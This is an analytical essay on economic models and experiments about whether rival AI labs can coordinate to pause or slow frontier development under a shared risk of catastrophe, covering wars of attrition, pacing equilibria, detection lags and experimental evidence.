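When one lab stops first, its rival keeps improving and the danger continues until news of the stop reaches the rival. To find when stopping first is still worthwhile, Fudenberg and Koh use an example in which a lab's own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The hazard rate λ is constant and greater than α, so the labs are at the ceiling from the start, and each would stop immediately if it knew that the other had.

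If both labs race forever, their profits grow at rate α − β until the disaster. With an interest rate of r, each dollar of current yearly profit is worth

V(race) = 1 / (r + λ − α + β)

If a lab stops first, its profits shrink at rate β until its rival gets the news and stops too. After that the lab has a safe income, worth 1/r for each dollar per year. Averaging over the possible lags gives

V(first) = (r + ω) / [r(r + λ + β + ω)]

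Setting the two values equal and multiplying out leaves ω(λ − α + β) = rα. The threshold is therefore

ω̄ = rα / (λ − α + β)

If news travels more slowly than ω̄, there is an equilibrium in which both labs race until the disaster happens, and there are others in which they stop. If it travels faster, both labs eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example.

With r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the threshold is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15. If the unit of time is a year, stopping first is worthwhile as long as the average lag is less than 15 years. At a 15-year lag, the rival has only a 1 in 16 chance of getting the news before the disaster. Stopping first is still worth the risk because a safe income is worth 10 years of current profit, while racing is worth only about 1.2 years.

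The limit is this long mainly because a hazard rate of 1 means a 63% chance of disaster each year. When the danger is barely large enough to make labs want to stop, they need news much sooner. The limit is six months when r and α are both 20%, λ is 21% and β is 1%.

The values in the paper's example violate its stated condition r > α − β, since r is 0.1 and α − β is 0.25. This condition keeps a lab's total discounted profits finite if both labs race forever without danger. But in the example the labs always face danger while they race, and that danger discounts future profits just as interest does. Profits are therefore finite as long as r + λ > α − β, which holds whenever λ > α, and the proofs require nothing more. So the violation seems harmless. Raising r to 0.3 would satisfy the condition and reduce the limit from 15 years to 5 without changing the argument.

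Even when news travels fast enough, each lab would rather stop second, because it keeps improving until it learns that the other has stopped, while the lab that stopped first loses customers. The game is therefore a war of attrition, but the prize is small. In the example, stopping second instead of first is worth roughly 7.5/ω years of profit, or about 0.14 years if the average lag is a week. Racing together costs each lab about 7.5 years of profit per year, so one extra week of it loses as much as the lab would gain by stopping second.

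In the basic game, rivals could hold out for decades because the prize did not depend on how quickly they noticed an exit. Here the prize is proportional to the lag, so the expected overshoot past the ceiling is of order 1/ω. Fudenberg and Koh prove an upper limit on this overshoot when news is fast enough, which in this example means an average lag of less than about 20 days. The limit is about five months for an average lag of a week, and about 15 days for a lag of a day. At a hazard rate of 1, a five-month overshoot would mean up to a one in three chance of disaster, though the actual overshoot may be much shorter than the limit.

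### A rival that might never stop

So far, each lab has been sure that its rival would stop if it had good reason to. Fudenberg and Koh now suppose that each lab might be a "crazy type" that never stops. In the basic war of attrition, the possibility of facing such a type can make a lab leave sooner. Here the danger continues if only one lab stops, so a lab that knows its rival is a crazy type does better to race. In the example, racing is worth 1.18 years of current profit, compared with 0.74 for stopping alone.

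If a rival is rational with probability p, the odds p/(1 − p) measure how much a lab trusts it. Two rational labs can end the race by stopping together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and the other follow.

Suppose they have agreed on a date. Either lab could break the agreement by continuing to develop until it has proof that the other has stopped. If the rival did stop, this is a mistake, because the lab prolongs a danger that it could have ended. If the rival is crazy, it saves the lab from stopping alone. The value of waiting for proof when the rival has already stopped is

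V(wait) = (r + ω) / [r(r + λ − α + ω)]

Let V(alone) be the value of stopping against a rival that never does. A lab will keep the agreement if the odds that its rival is rational are at least

[V(race) − V(alone)] / [1/r − V(wait)]

It will stop first, without an agreed date, if the odds are at least

[V(race) − V(alone)] / [V(first) − V(race)]

The numerator of both fractions is the loss from stopping alone, which is 0.44 here. When news travels faster, a side loses less by waiting for proof, so stopping together requires more trust. A rational rival also follows sooner, so stopping first requires less trust.

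These requirements create three zones of trust. If the odds are too low for either kind of coordination, no lab ever stops, and the disaster is certain. If the odds are high enough for stopping together but not for stopping first, one equilibrium has rational labs stopping immediately and another has them racing forever. If the odds are high enough for stopping first, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. The table shows what happens in the example when the odds are 0.09.

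| Average lag | Odds needed to stop together | Odds needed to stop first | Outcome at odds of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 years | 0.078 | 0.349 | Labs may stop together or race forever |
| 1 year | 0.139 | 0.124 | No lab ever stops |
| 6 months | 0.227 | 0.086 | Racing forever is not an equilibrium |

An agreement to stop together breaks down when the detection speed ω rises above about 0.43, an average lag of 2.3 years. Labs become willing to stop first only when ω reaches about 1.79, a lag of just under seven months. Between those speeds, faster detection leaves the labs worse off than slower detection. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* reports a similar result from an earlier model, in which developers who know more about their position in the race can face a higher overall risk of disaster.

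The coordination that returns at 1.79 is rather weak. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the chance of two rational labs racing forever is at most the square of a ratio, the odds needed to stop first divided by the actual odds. That limit is 90% with a six-month lag. With instant news it is still 30%, and the labs can be certain of avoiding an endless race only if one leads and the other follows.

Odds of 0.09 are also very low, because they mean each lab thinks its rival has only an 8% chance of being rational. If the labs are right, both are rational less than 1% of the time, and the rest of the time at least one races until the disaster. At such low odds, the speed of detection matters mainly when both labs are rational but wrongly suspect each other.

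But faster detection can have this double effect even when distrust is less extreme. Suppose r is 10%, λ is 20%, α is 15% and β is 10%, and each lab thinks its rival is equally likely to be rational or crazy. An agreement to stop together then breaks down when the average lag falls below about 5.5 years, and labs become willing to stop first when it falls below about 3.75 years. In both examples, the harmful lags are longer than six months, so a monitoring system that revealed a stop within weeks would avoid the problem unless trust was too low. No speed of detection is enough if a lab puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 5% in the paper's example, or 20% in this one.

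A lab that thinks the danger is small can look like a crazy type without being irrational. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but adding that "we would stop" if Anthropic came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. By that account, Anthropic could stop, but its rivals have to guess what evidence would change its mind. The model assumes that everyone knows the hazard rate, but in reality, disagreement about the danger is probably a more common reason than irrationality to doubt that a rival will stop.

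### What a lab keeps after it stops

A lab that stops in this model loses only the customers its rival wins through later progress. Independent labs like Anthropic and OpenAI would probably lose much more, because their investors are paying for the prospect that they stay at the frontier.

To add such a loss to the example, suppose that when a lab stops, its profits fall immediately and permanently to a fraction of what they were, in addition to any erosion by the rival.

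| Share of profits kept after stopping | Longest average lag at which stopping first pays |
|---|---|
| All | 15 years |
| Half | 3.5 years |
| One fifth | 7 months |
| Less than one sixth | None |

A lab that would keep less than a sixth of its profits if it stopped would continue even after learning that its rival had stopped. Faster detection can't change that, but a payment for stopping could. This extension is not in the paper, and the exact numbers depend on the invented values, but it shows how much the encouraging results rely on labs being able to afford to stop.

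It also helps explain an apparent conflict with the basic war of attrition, where a larger exit loss prolongs the contest. Here, stronger erosion by a rival makes stopping easier, and raising β from 0.25 to 0.5 extends the longest workable lag from 15 years to 20. A lab can avoid an exit loss by staying in the race, but it can't avoid erosion that way, because its rival's progress reduces its profits for as long as the race lasts. If it stops, the erosion ends once the rival gets the news and stops too. At an average lag of 15 years, the higher β reduces the value of racing by 23% and the value of stopping first by only 15%.

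This result depends on holding α fixed while β rises. Frontier labs compete for many of the same customers, so a lab that loses more from a rival's progress probably also gains more from its own. If both α and β rise by 0.25, the longest workable lag falls from 15 years to 10, so fiercer competition may make stopping harder.

A real lab would face both kinds of loss. It suffers erosion if customers leave because a rival now has a better model, and this would end if the rival also stopped. It suffers an exit loss if investors and researchers leave because it has given up on the frontier, and the rival's stopping might not bring them back. An agreement that everyone stops at the same time would therefore protect a lab much better against erosion than against exit losses.

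### Lingering danger, unequal labs and restarts

In the main model, the danger ends when both labs stop, but people could still steal or misuse a model that already exists. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh instead keep the hazard rate λ at the level it had reached when the last lab stopped. Stopping then only prevents the danger from growing, so a lab compares the growth in its profits with λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is how quickly the hazard rate rises with further progress. If the hazard rate is constant, λ′ is zero and no lab ever stops, however great the danger. If it rises exponentially, a lab also never stops if its own progress always raises its profits at a faster rate than the hazard rate grows.

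In another extension, each lab still developing adds to the danger. The ceiling then depends on the hazard rate with one lab left, because the last lab faces that rate when it decides whether to stop. The extra danger from having more labs in the race therefore does not lower the ceiling that Fudenberg and Koh can guarantee.

More labs also make trust harder. If a lab has four rivals and thinks each has an independent 90% chance of being rational, it should see a 66% chance that all four are, and one irrational lab is enough to keep the danger going. Limiting the number of serious competitors might therefore make coordination easier, though it would also leave more power with those that remained.

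The assumption that the labs start level also matters, because two labs that have always been level avoid a problem that a leader would face. Only the leader's technology affects the danger, so a lab that is behind can catch up without making anyone less safe. A leader that stopped would therefore lose its advantage before its rival had any safety reason to stop.

Fudenberg and Koh justify assuming that a lab cannot restart by saying that rebuilding its teams and infrastructure may be too costly. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a plan designed to avoid that cost. One lab stops its capability research, moves the researchers to products and alignment, and resumes if other labs do not follow. In the model's terms, this would reduce the loss from stopping alone, and halving that loss would roughly halve the odds needed for either kind of coordination. Working on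 products would also protect the lab's profits. But a rival would have less reason to follow a lab that could restart at any time, because the rival could no longer count on the danger ending for good.

Irving also points out that a conditional pause requires a company to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies tend not to do. In the model, the evidence is conclusive and a rational lab stops as soon as it arrives. If a real lab's board spent six months debating whether its rival had stopped, the rival would be just as exposed as if detection had taken six months longer.

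## When labs can slow down and speed up again

A lab has good reason to fear stopping first if it can never restart. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a paper from September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh drop the assumption that stopping is final. In their model, two labs each choose a speed between zero and a maximum, and either can change its speed at any moment. Safety research also makes progress of its own, unlike in the stopping model.

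The model represents this progress as a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of a lab's full speed. There is no danger while the leading lab is at or below the threshold. Once that lab is above it, a disaster that ends both labs' profits can happen at any time, and the hazard rate rises or stays the same as the lab moves further above the threshold. As before, a lab's own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

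A lab with the racing strategy always goes at full speed. A lab with the pacing strategy bases its speed on both labs' positions. If the labs are level, they race up to the threshold and then move with it at speed g. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. A lab that is behind races until it draws level, while the leader usually holds back. The leader loses its advantage, which it could keep only by going above the threshold. As in the stopping model, its rival can catch up without adding to the danger.

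### Three levels of danger

If both labs race from the threshold, their profits grow at rate α − β, but the danger may grow too. The effective hazard, λₑ, is the constant hazard rate that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is under the actual one. The value of racing then has the same formula as in the stopping model, where r is the interest rate:

V(race) = 1 / (r − α + β + λₑ)

If both labs pace, their profits grow more slowly but without danger:

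V(pace) = 1 / [r − g(α − β)]

Pacing is an equilibrium when λₑ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and above that value it is worth more than racing. If a leader knows that its rival will race regardless, slowing to the threshold's speed means giving up growth of (1 − g)α and getting nothing in return from the rival. The leader will therefore slow down only if λₑ is above (1 − g)α, and above that value racing is no longer an equilibrium.

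If α is 50% a year, β is 25%, r is 30%, and the threshold rises at half of full speed, the two borders are 12.5% and 25%. The table gives values in years of current profit. In the fourth column, the leader is so far ahead that its rival never catches up.

| Effective hazard | Both pace | Both race | Leader paces, rival races | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 | 6.7 | 3.3 | Racing only |
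| 20% | 5.7 | 4.0 | 3.3 | Racing and pacing |
| 30% | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.3 | Pacing only |

At a hazard rate of 10% a year, both labs would rather race together than pace together, so they have no reason to agree to pace. The public might prefer that they pace, since that rate means a 39% chance of disaster within five years and the labs count only their own profits. At 20%, the labs are in a stag hunt, where both do best if they pace together but each would race if it expected the other to. At 30%, a leader would hold back even if its rival never did.

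There is no row in which both labs want to pace but cannot keep to it. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that if the hazard rate never exceeds (1 − g)α, labs can sustain permanent pacing if and only if both prefer it to racing at every point, because each can threaten to race forever after any breach. The option to restart therefore helps enforce the agreement here, whereas in the stopping model it made a conditional pause less convincing to rivals.

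Reversibility also reduces what a lab can lose by going first. In one of the paper's examples, a lab with a small lead can either race or hold back until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader resumes racing and has lost only 1.5% of its value. If the rival paces instead, the paper's formulas imply a gain of about 7%. The leader should therefore hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 17% likely to pace. But the danger in this example is close to the upper border, where slowing down is almost worthwhile even if the rival keeps racing. Larger leads are also harder to give up. In the 20% row above, and with a hazard rate that is constant above the threshold, a leader would rather race forever than give up more than about two years of full-speed progress.

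Labs can also pause too late. Those already above the threshold remain in danger during a pause until safety catches up. In the same 20% case, two evenly matched labs pause only if safety will catch up in less than about 15 months. Otherwise they race forever, as would a single profit-seeking owner who set one speed for both labs.

Labs can also cooperate by taking turns racing. Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium of this kind for some cases in the middle range. Any departure from it starts a permanent race. With the values above, this works at a constant hazard of 15%. Both labs earn more than they would by pacing, even though the first turn already takes them above the threshold.

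### Why faster safety research may not end the race

When the threshold rises faster, a pacing lab gives up less growth. If the hazard rate jumps to 20% as soon as a lab crosses the threshold, racing is the only equilibrium in the example when g is below 0.2. Racing and pacing are both equilibria when g is between 0.2 and 0.6, and pacing is the only one when g is above 0.6.

But faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, because racing labs pull away from the threshold more slowly. Suppose the hazard rate starts at zero and rises by two percentage points for each year of full-speed progress above the threshold. As g approaches 1, both the extra growth from racing and the danger shrink towards zero. The ratio of λₑ to 1 − g then approaches 40%, below the 50% needed to rule out racing. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium however fast safety research is.

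Even in the bottom row of the table, two labs that are level are in equilibrium if both race, in the basic sense that neither gains by changing only its own strategy. If one lab is sure to race, the other cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the racing lab determines how great the danger is. Fudenberg and Koh exclude this outcome by also requiring each strategy to make sense when one lab is ahead. A leader facing a 30% hazard would hold back, so its rival should not expect it to race forever. Faster safety research can therefore make endless racing less credible, but it cannot help when the labs are level and each is certain the other will never slow down.

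Impatience makes pacing harder when danger builds gradually, because an impatient lab gives less weight to the high hazards late in a race. In this model, a company that manages itself by time-discounted revenue, as OpenAI now does, would be a less reliable partner.

### Models that rivals cannot see

So far each lab has seen the other's capabilities immediately, but real labs have models they have not yet released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. Rivals see only deployed models, which profits and danger also depend on.

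A lab that breaks an agreement to pace can now race unnoticed for the length of the lag, L. Its rival then starts racing too, but both have the same top speed, so the rival never closes the gap. The cheater keeps a lead of (1 − g)L and earns higher profits until the disaster. With the same values as before and a hazard rate that is constant above the threshold, the paper's formula gives these limits:

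| Hazard rate above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 13% | 3 months |
| 15% | 14 months |
| 20% | 4.5 years |
| 25% or more | No limit |

When the danger is barely large enough for labs to prefer pacing, a few months of secrecy are enough to break an agreement. If the danger is 25% or more, a lab would pace even if its rivals could never find out what it was doing, as long as it expected them to pace too.

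In the stopping model, faster detection could leave distrustful labs worse off. When labs can slow down and speed up again, faster detection only helps, because it gives a cheater less time to build a lead. The two results do not conflict, because the second model leaves out the irrational rivals that caused the problem in the stopping model. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could detect cheating sooner by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests frontier models, track their unreleased systems.

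### Why labs race so fast

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is much less optimistic about voluntary restraint. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much faster three labs would develop frontier AI if they competed than if they followed a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

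Each lab chooses once what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest serves customers. Computing power doubles every six months. Using capable models and training stronger ones are both dangerous, and each year of safety research cuts later danger by about 64%. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. Otherwise, each lab keeps its business and one also wins a prize. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize, from 33% when all three are level to 55% when it is a year ahead of two level rivals.

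Gan calls the danger that an extra month of delay removes the "value of a month". It falls as labs slow down, because they have then already removed much of the danger. Under a common rule that maximises their joint profits, labs slow down until the value of a month equals the monthly interest rate r. When N labs choose separately, each stops slowing down much earlier, when the value of a month reaches

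Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The interest rate is multiplied by N because a lab bears the whole loss from its own delay, but its caution also protects its rivals, so it gets only one Nth of the benefit. The rest of the formula is what the lab hopes to gain by taking the prize from the others. The industry gains nothing from that contest, because one of the labs wins the prize however fast they go.

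With an interest rate of 0.25% a month, a κ of 7.5% and a π of one half, the three labs stop at 8.25%, 33 times the figure under a common rule. The table shows what happens when Gan removes each cause of racing. The 37-month figure comes from applying the paper's formula to the research share Gan reports.

| | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
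|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Labs race, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A share of 0.06% is close to a pause at first. But computing power grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months, so by the end that share is larger than the lab's total computing power at the start. If the rule also made every lab spend 25% on safety research, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%. A rule that could delay arrival by at most 12 months would leave the chance at 47%.

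The share of the race that Gan attributes to the contest depends on which cause he removes first. If he removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If labs first count all the danger they add, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the harm it does gives three times as much weight, relative to that harm, to everything it gains from speed, including a better chance at the prize.

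### One careful lab, or fewer labs

If one lab alone cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. The rivals hardly react to milder restraint. If the lab cuts its share to 10%, they cut theirs to 46%.

When one of three labs slows down slightly, its rivals may speed up. Gan finds that they slow down too if the prize is worth more than three times what a lab keeps without it, and speed up if it is worth less. In his main example, the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so the rivals do not respond to a very small slowdown.

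A June 2026 working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, described by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), reaches a more hopeful conclusion about leading by example. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, competitors in their model should slow down when one company convincingly commits to caution, and all of them can end up better off. Rivals in Gan's model also slow down when one lab restrains itself severely, so on this point the models differ mainly in how much that restraint helps. In Gan's, two labs at 35% are still dangerous.

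The number of labs matters more. With two labs, Gan's formula gives a capability research share of 11% and a 53% chance of catastrophe. With four, the share reaches its 95% maximum and the risk is 81%. These figures assume that each lab contributes a smaller part of the danger when there are more labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount, competition for the prize is strongest with three labs, and each may slow down when more join, but the total risk still rises with every added lab from one to five. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already found, in a one-shot model of the race, that the danger usually increases when there are more teams or when teams know more about everyone's capabilities.

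### Publishing everything

Full publication would slow Gan's labs just as much as the common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same technology, so none could get ahead and there would be no contest. Each lab's research would also advance every other lab. A lab deciding whether to go slightly faster would therefore face the same ratio of danger to benefit as the whole industry, and would no longer discount the danger relative to its own gain.

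This only works if publication is complete and immediate. A delay gives the lab that made the discovery a head start, and any research it keeps secret brings back part of the contest. The model leaves out the possibility that foreign rivals could use the findings. It also leaves out what criminals might do with published methods, because the catastrophe it considers is a loss of control over AI. A lab that published while its rivals kept their secrets would give away its lead, so labs would probably need a binding rule to publish as much as they need one to slow down.

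Requiring more safety research without limiting speed is less effective. If every lab has to use 25% of its computing power for safety, racing labs raise their capability research to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord, voluntary commitments that six companies signed in September 2026, not to slow the race.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan's figures describe a scenario and are not a forecast. The 18 months, the 75% and the three labs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a policy proposal in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offers them "for the sake of example". The group also guesses that strict regulation could reduce the risk to 40%. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would have this effect and uses that assumption to work out how productive safety research is.

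Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then picks the value of κ that makes this their best choice. The contest's effect is therefore whatever part of the assumed speed interest and uncounted danger don't explain, and nobody has measured it. Labs may also race fast because they think the danger is much lower than 75%. At 25%, the contest accounts for only 44% of the gap on average. Below about 12%, no value of κ fits, because the other two causes already push labs past the 50% share. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, though a fast takeoff should be more dangerous than the average future they had in mind.

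The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger then falls in fewer months, so a lab can avoid much of its exposure by moving quickly. If its rivals choose 50%, the lab does better by going either much faster or much slower. This limitation matters because the median forecasts from the AI Futures Project's own model, as Gan reports them, range from 9 to 18 months. If Gan keeps κ at its original value, labs facing a takeoff of a year or less race at the 95% limit instead of the assumed 50%, which makes the race worse. With a 36-month takeoff, the results hardly change.

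The fit also fails if the 12-month pause would leave the risk above about 49%, or if more than about 79% of the danger comes from using models rather than training new ones. In the extreme case where labs learn nothing about safety while they wait, delay only prolongs the danger, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

### Why only one model needs a binding rule

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would not hold. His formulas give payoffs as multiples of what a lab's business is worth without the prize. If all three labs follow the rule, each can expect about 1.6, after allowing for delay and danger. If all three race, each can expect about 0.5. A lab that goes back to 50% research while the others keep to the rule can expect about 2.2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the labs cannot escape it because each chooses its speed only once, so the others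 cannot speed up in response to a cheater.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, labs can react to each other. If labs in Gan's model could too, they would resume racing when they noticed a breach, and if they noticed quickly, the cheater's payoff would be closer to 0.5 than 2.2. A voluntary agreement might then hold under the same payoffs. Gan acknowledges that letting labs observe each other's leads and change their speeds could alter his results. His conclusion about pledges is therefore best read as applying to labs that cannot detect a breach in time to respond.

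The models also differ in what a lab risks by speeding up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, labs that pace themselves along the threshold are completely safe until one of them goes above it, so a cheater creates all the danger it then faces. Gan's model has no safe level of capability, and one lab's extra speed only adds to a risk that all three labs already share. Pacing also requires the labs to agree on where the threshold is. If one lab has a higher estimate of progress in safety research than its rival, it will look like a cheater while believing it is keeping the agreement.

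Labs would need to react fastest late in the takeoff. At full speed, the second half of Gan's capability scale takes only about three months, so a lab that broke an agreement near the end might finish before its rivals had confirmed the breach. His companion paper on rival countries, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), finds that the time available to respond also shrinks during a pause, because computing power keeps growing while capabilities stay the same.

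## What experiments and exit data show

The models discussed so far assume that companies work out their best strategies exactly and expect their rivals to do the same. Economists have tested this by having people play wars of attrition for small sums of money. They have also studied real industries that companies left, where the stakes are higher but researchers can't control the conditions.

### Do weaker players leave first?

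In *War of Attrition*, Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010) tested Fudenberg and Tirole's model of exit from a duopoly on 190 people at two American universities. In each of 20 rounds, two players began in the same market, where each earned 100 points a second. A player who left could not return, and the one who stayed then earned 400 points a second. Each player also had a running cost that the other could not see, and the round had a 1% chance of ending every second. In half of the sessions the costs ranged from 95 to 405 points a second, and in the other half from 40 to 460.

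A player with a cost below 100 makes a profit even when sharing the market, so they should never leave. A player with a cost above 400 should leave immediately. Between those levels, players with higher costs should leave sooner. For a cost of 250, the middle of both ranges, the paper's equation puts the exit at about 30 seconds in the narrow range and 23 seconds in the wide one. The wait is shorter in the wide range because the rival has a 14% chance of never leaving, compared with less than 2% in the narrow range.

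Players behaved much as the model predicts. In the later rounds, the higher-cost player left first 76% of the time and the lower-cost player 18% of the time, and the remaining rounds ended before anyone left. When the two costs were far apart, the higher-cost player almost always left first. The median exit time matched the prediction exactly, and contests were shorter in the wide-range sessions. The paper reports 3,800 contests, but 190 people playing 20 rounds in pairs would play only 1,900, so it seems to count each contest once for each player. The double counting hardly affects the results because the statistical tests compare whole sessions.

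The experiment is good evidence that the company with higher costs tends to leave first. It is also some evidence that players give up sooner when their rival might be a type that never leaves. But the players knew exactly how likely such a rival was, whereas an AI lab can only guess.

In half of the sessions, players who stayed gave up money they could have earned outside the market, instead of paying a cost. This made no detectable difference to when they left. But players lost nothing by leaving, and they took home about $15 on average. The experiment therefore does not test the prediction that matters most for AI labs, which is that people hold out longer when leaving would hurt them.

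### Giving up early

*Less fighting than expected* (Hörisch and Kirchkamp, 2008) reports a similar contest with 282 participants at the University of Mannheim. Two players competed for a prize of 100 points, each paying a private cost every second until one gave up. In the main version, costs ranged from 2.2 to 4.4 points a second, for which the paper's formula predicts an average contest of about 14 seconds.

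Players with higher costs again gave up sooner, but the amount of fighting fell about 21% short of the prediction. When players typed in their maximum time beforehand instead of watching a clock, the shortfall was about 11%. Playing six rounds in a row against the same person made no difference, so a tacit agreement to fight less probably does not explain the result. Players also did not move closer to the prediction with practice. Risk aversion would make people give up sooner, but Hörisch and Kirchkamp do not know why the running clock had this effect.

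The prediction is also less certain than in the American experiment. Everyone at Mannheim lost money while both players stayed, so nobody could be a type that never leaves. The 14-second prediction also comes from only one of the game's many equilibria, the one in which both players follow the same strategy.

By contrast, people usually bid too much in auctions where everyone, including the winner, pays their full bid. Four of the five earlier studies that Hörisch and Kirchkamp list found this. AI labs face both kinds of contest. They commit money to data centres before they know what their rivals will spend, as in the auction, and then watch their losses accumulate, as with the Mannheim clock. If executives behave like the participants in these experiments, labs might overspend on preparation and still give up sooner than the theory predicts. This is a guess, since executives spend other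 people's money and have boards to answer to.

Knowing a rival's costs does not reliably end a contest. Oprea and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman in which three players knew each other's payoffs and one had to give way for the benefit of all. In theory, one particular player should have given way, but that player did so only 41% of the time. Even if AI labs all published their accounts, they might still disagree about who ought to leave.

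### A race with a private risk

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment on AI. In it, 338 people played online in pairs, each running a company developing a technology. In every round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more right away. A race lasted nine rounds on average, and the company that got furthest won 100 points.

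A winner who had played unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The table shows roughly what each player can expect from a nine-round race, assuming tied players split the prize and both face the risk.

| Maximum risk | Both always play safe | Both always play unsafe |
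|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 |

At the two higher risk levels, both players do much better if neither takes risks. But a player who makes just one unsafe choice against a rival who always plays safe wins the whole prize, which is worth about 99 points even at the highest risk level. The temptation resembles that of a prisoner's dilemma, although a rival who notices can respond in the next round.

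People often played unsafe at every risk level, and raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. Their general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered both effects as hypotheses in advance.

The researchers then looked for other patterns. When a race was level and a player had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. After a round in which both had played safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of switching to unsafe. But for a player who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, a larger lead was estimated to raise the odds of playing unsafe again. The claim in the paper's title therefore holds only in some situations, and the evidence for it is exploratory.

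The finding that players match a rival's last move is more convincing, because people do the same in many repeated games. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing agreements depend on this behaviour, but matching can also keep a race going after one unsafe choice.

In this experiment, however, a reckless player can ruin only itself, so a careful player has no reason to fear a rival's choices except for losing the prize. Fernández Domingos and Han leave coordinated slowdowns to future work. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI that academics have run since 2019, simulates the race in more detail. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that its simulations support fears that competition drives reckless adoption. But a role-play without payoffs is better evidence of what people think a lab would do than of what they would do with something to lose.

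### Shared disasters and talking

Researchers who study natural resources have run experiments in which everyone suffers the same loss. In one, groups of four students harvested a shared, renewable stock and earned 5 Swedish kronor for every unit they took. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre (2016), 20 groups faced a possible abrupt change in the resource and 21 did not. Students chose their harvests anonymously but could discuss them, and they learned the group's total after each round.

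*Potential Disasters can Turn the Tragedy into Success* found that groups facing the threat of an abrupt drop overexploited the stock less and managed it more efficiently. It argues that the threat led people to communicate more effectively. This supports the idea that the threat of a shared disaster can help rivals stop together. However, the students were not trying to drive each other out and could keep harvesting at a moderate rate, so their situation is closer to a cap on AI capabilities than to an exit from the race.

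People seem much better at cooperating to avoid a catastrophe when they know where the danger begins. In climate experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophic loss for everyone. They usually succeeded when they knew the required amount, but cooperation collapsed when it was uncertain. People then pledged less than they had proposed and contributed less than they had pledged. Nobody knows which level of AI capability would be catastrophic, which suggests that voluntary agreements would be hard to sustain. Labs could instead agree on a limit they can measure, even if the real danger begins elsewhere, but each would still have to believe that crossing that limit was worth avoiding.

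Cooperation also depends on how quickly people can respond. Friedman and Oprea found extremely high rates of cooperation in simple two-player games when players could change their moves at any moment. This freedom helped less with four players. In *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-goods Experiment*, Oprea, Charness and Friedman (2014) attribute this to coordination problems, which largely disappeared when the four could communicate freely. The median player then contributed everything to the common pool, and contributions showed no sign of declining over the ten minutes.

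These results suggest that two labs that see each other's moves might keep to a slowdown without much discussion, while four would need to talk. The results also fit Fudenberg and Koh's model of reversible slowdowns. But labs can hide their models and have much more to lose than contributors to a common pool, who can see their partners' choices and lose only a little money if someone cheats. Nobody seems to have run an experiment that combines a race, a shared disaster and a heavy loss for whoever leaves.

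### How long did cinemas hold out?

Real markets have larger stakes than experiments. American cinemas lost much of their audience to television in the 1950s, and most had a single screen, so they could not shrink gradually. *Estimating a War of Attrition* (Takahashi, 2013) studies 9,768 of them in 2,606 counties between 1949 and 1955. About 19% of the cinemas closed. The paper adapts Fudenberg and Tirole's model to more than two firms and uses the spread of television to estimate how quickly demand fell in each county.

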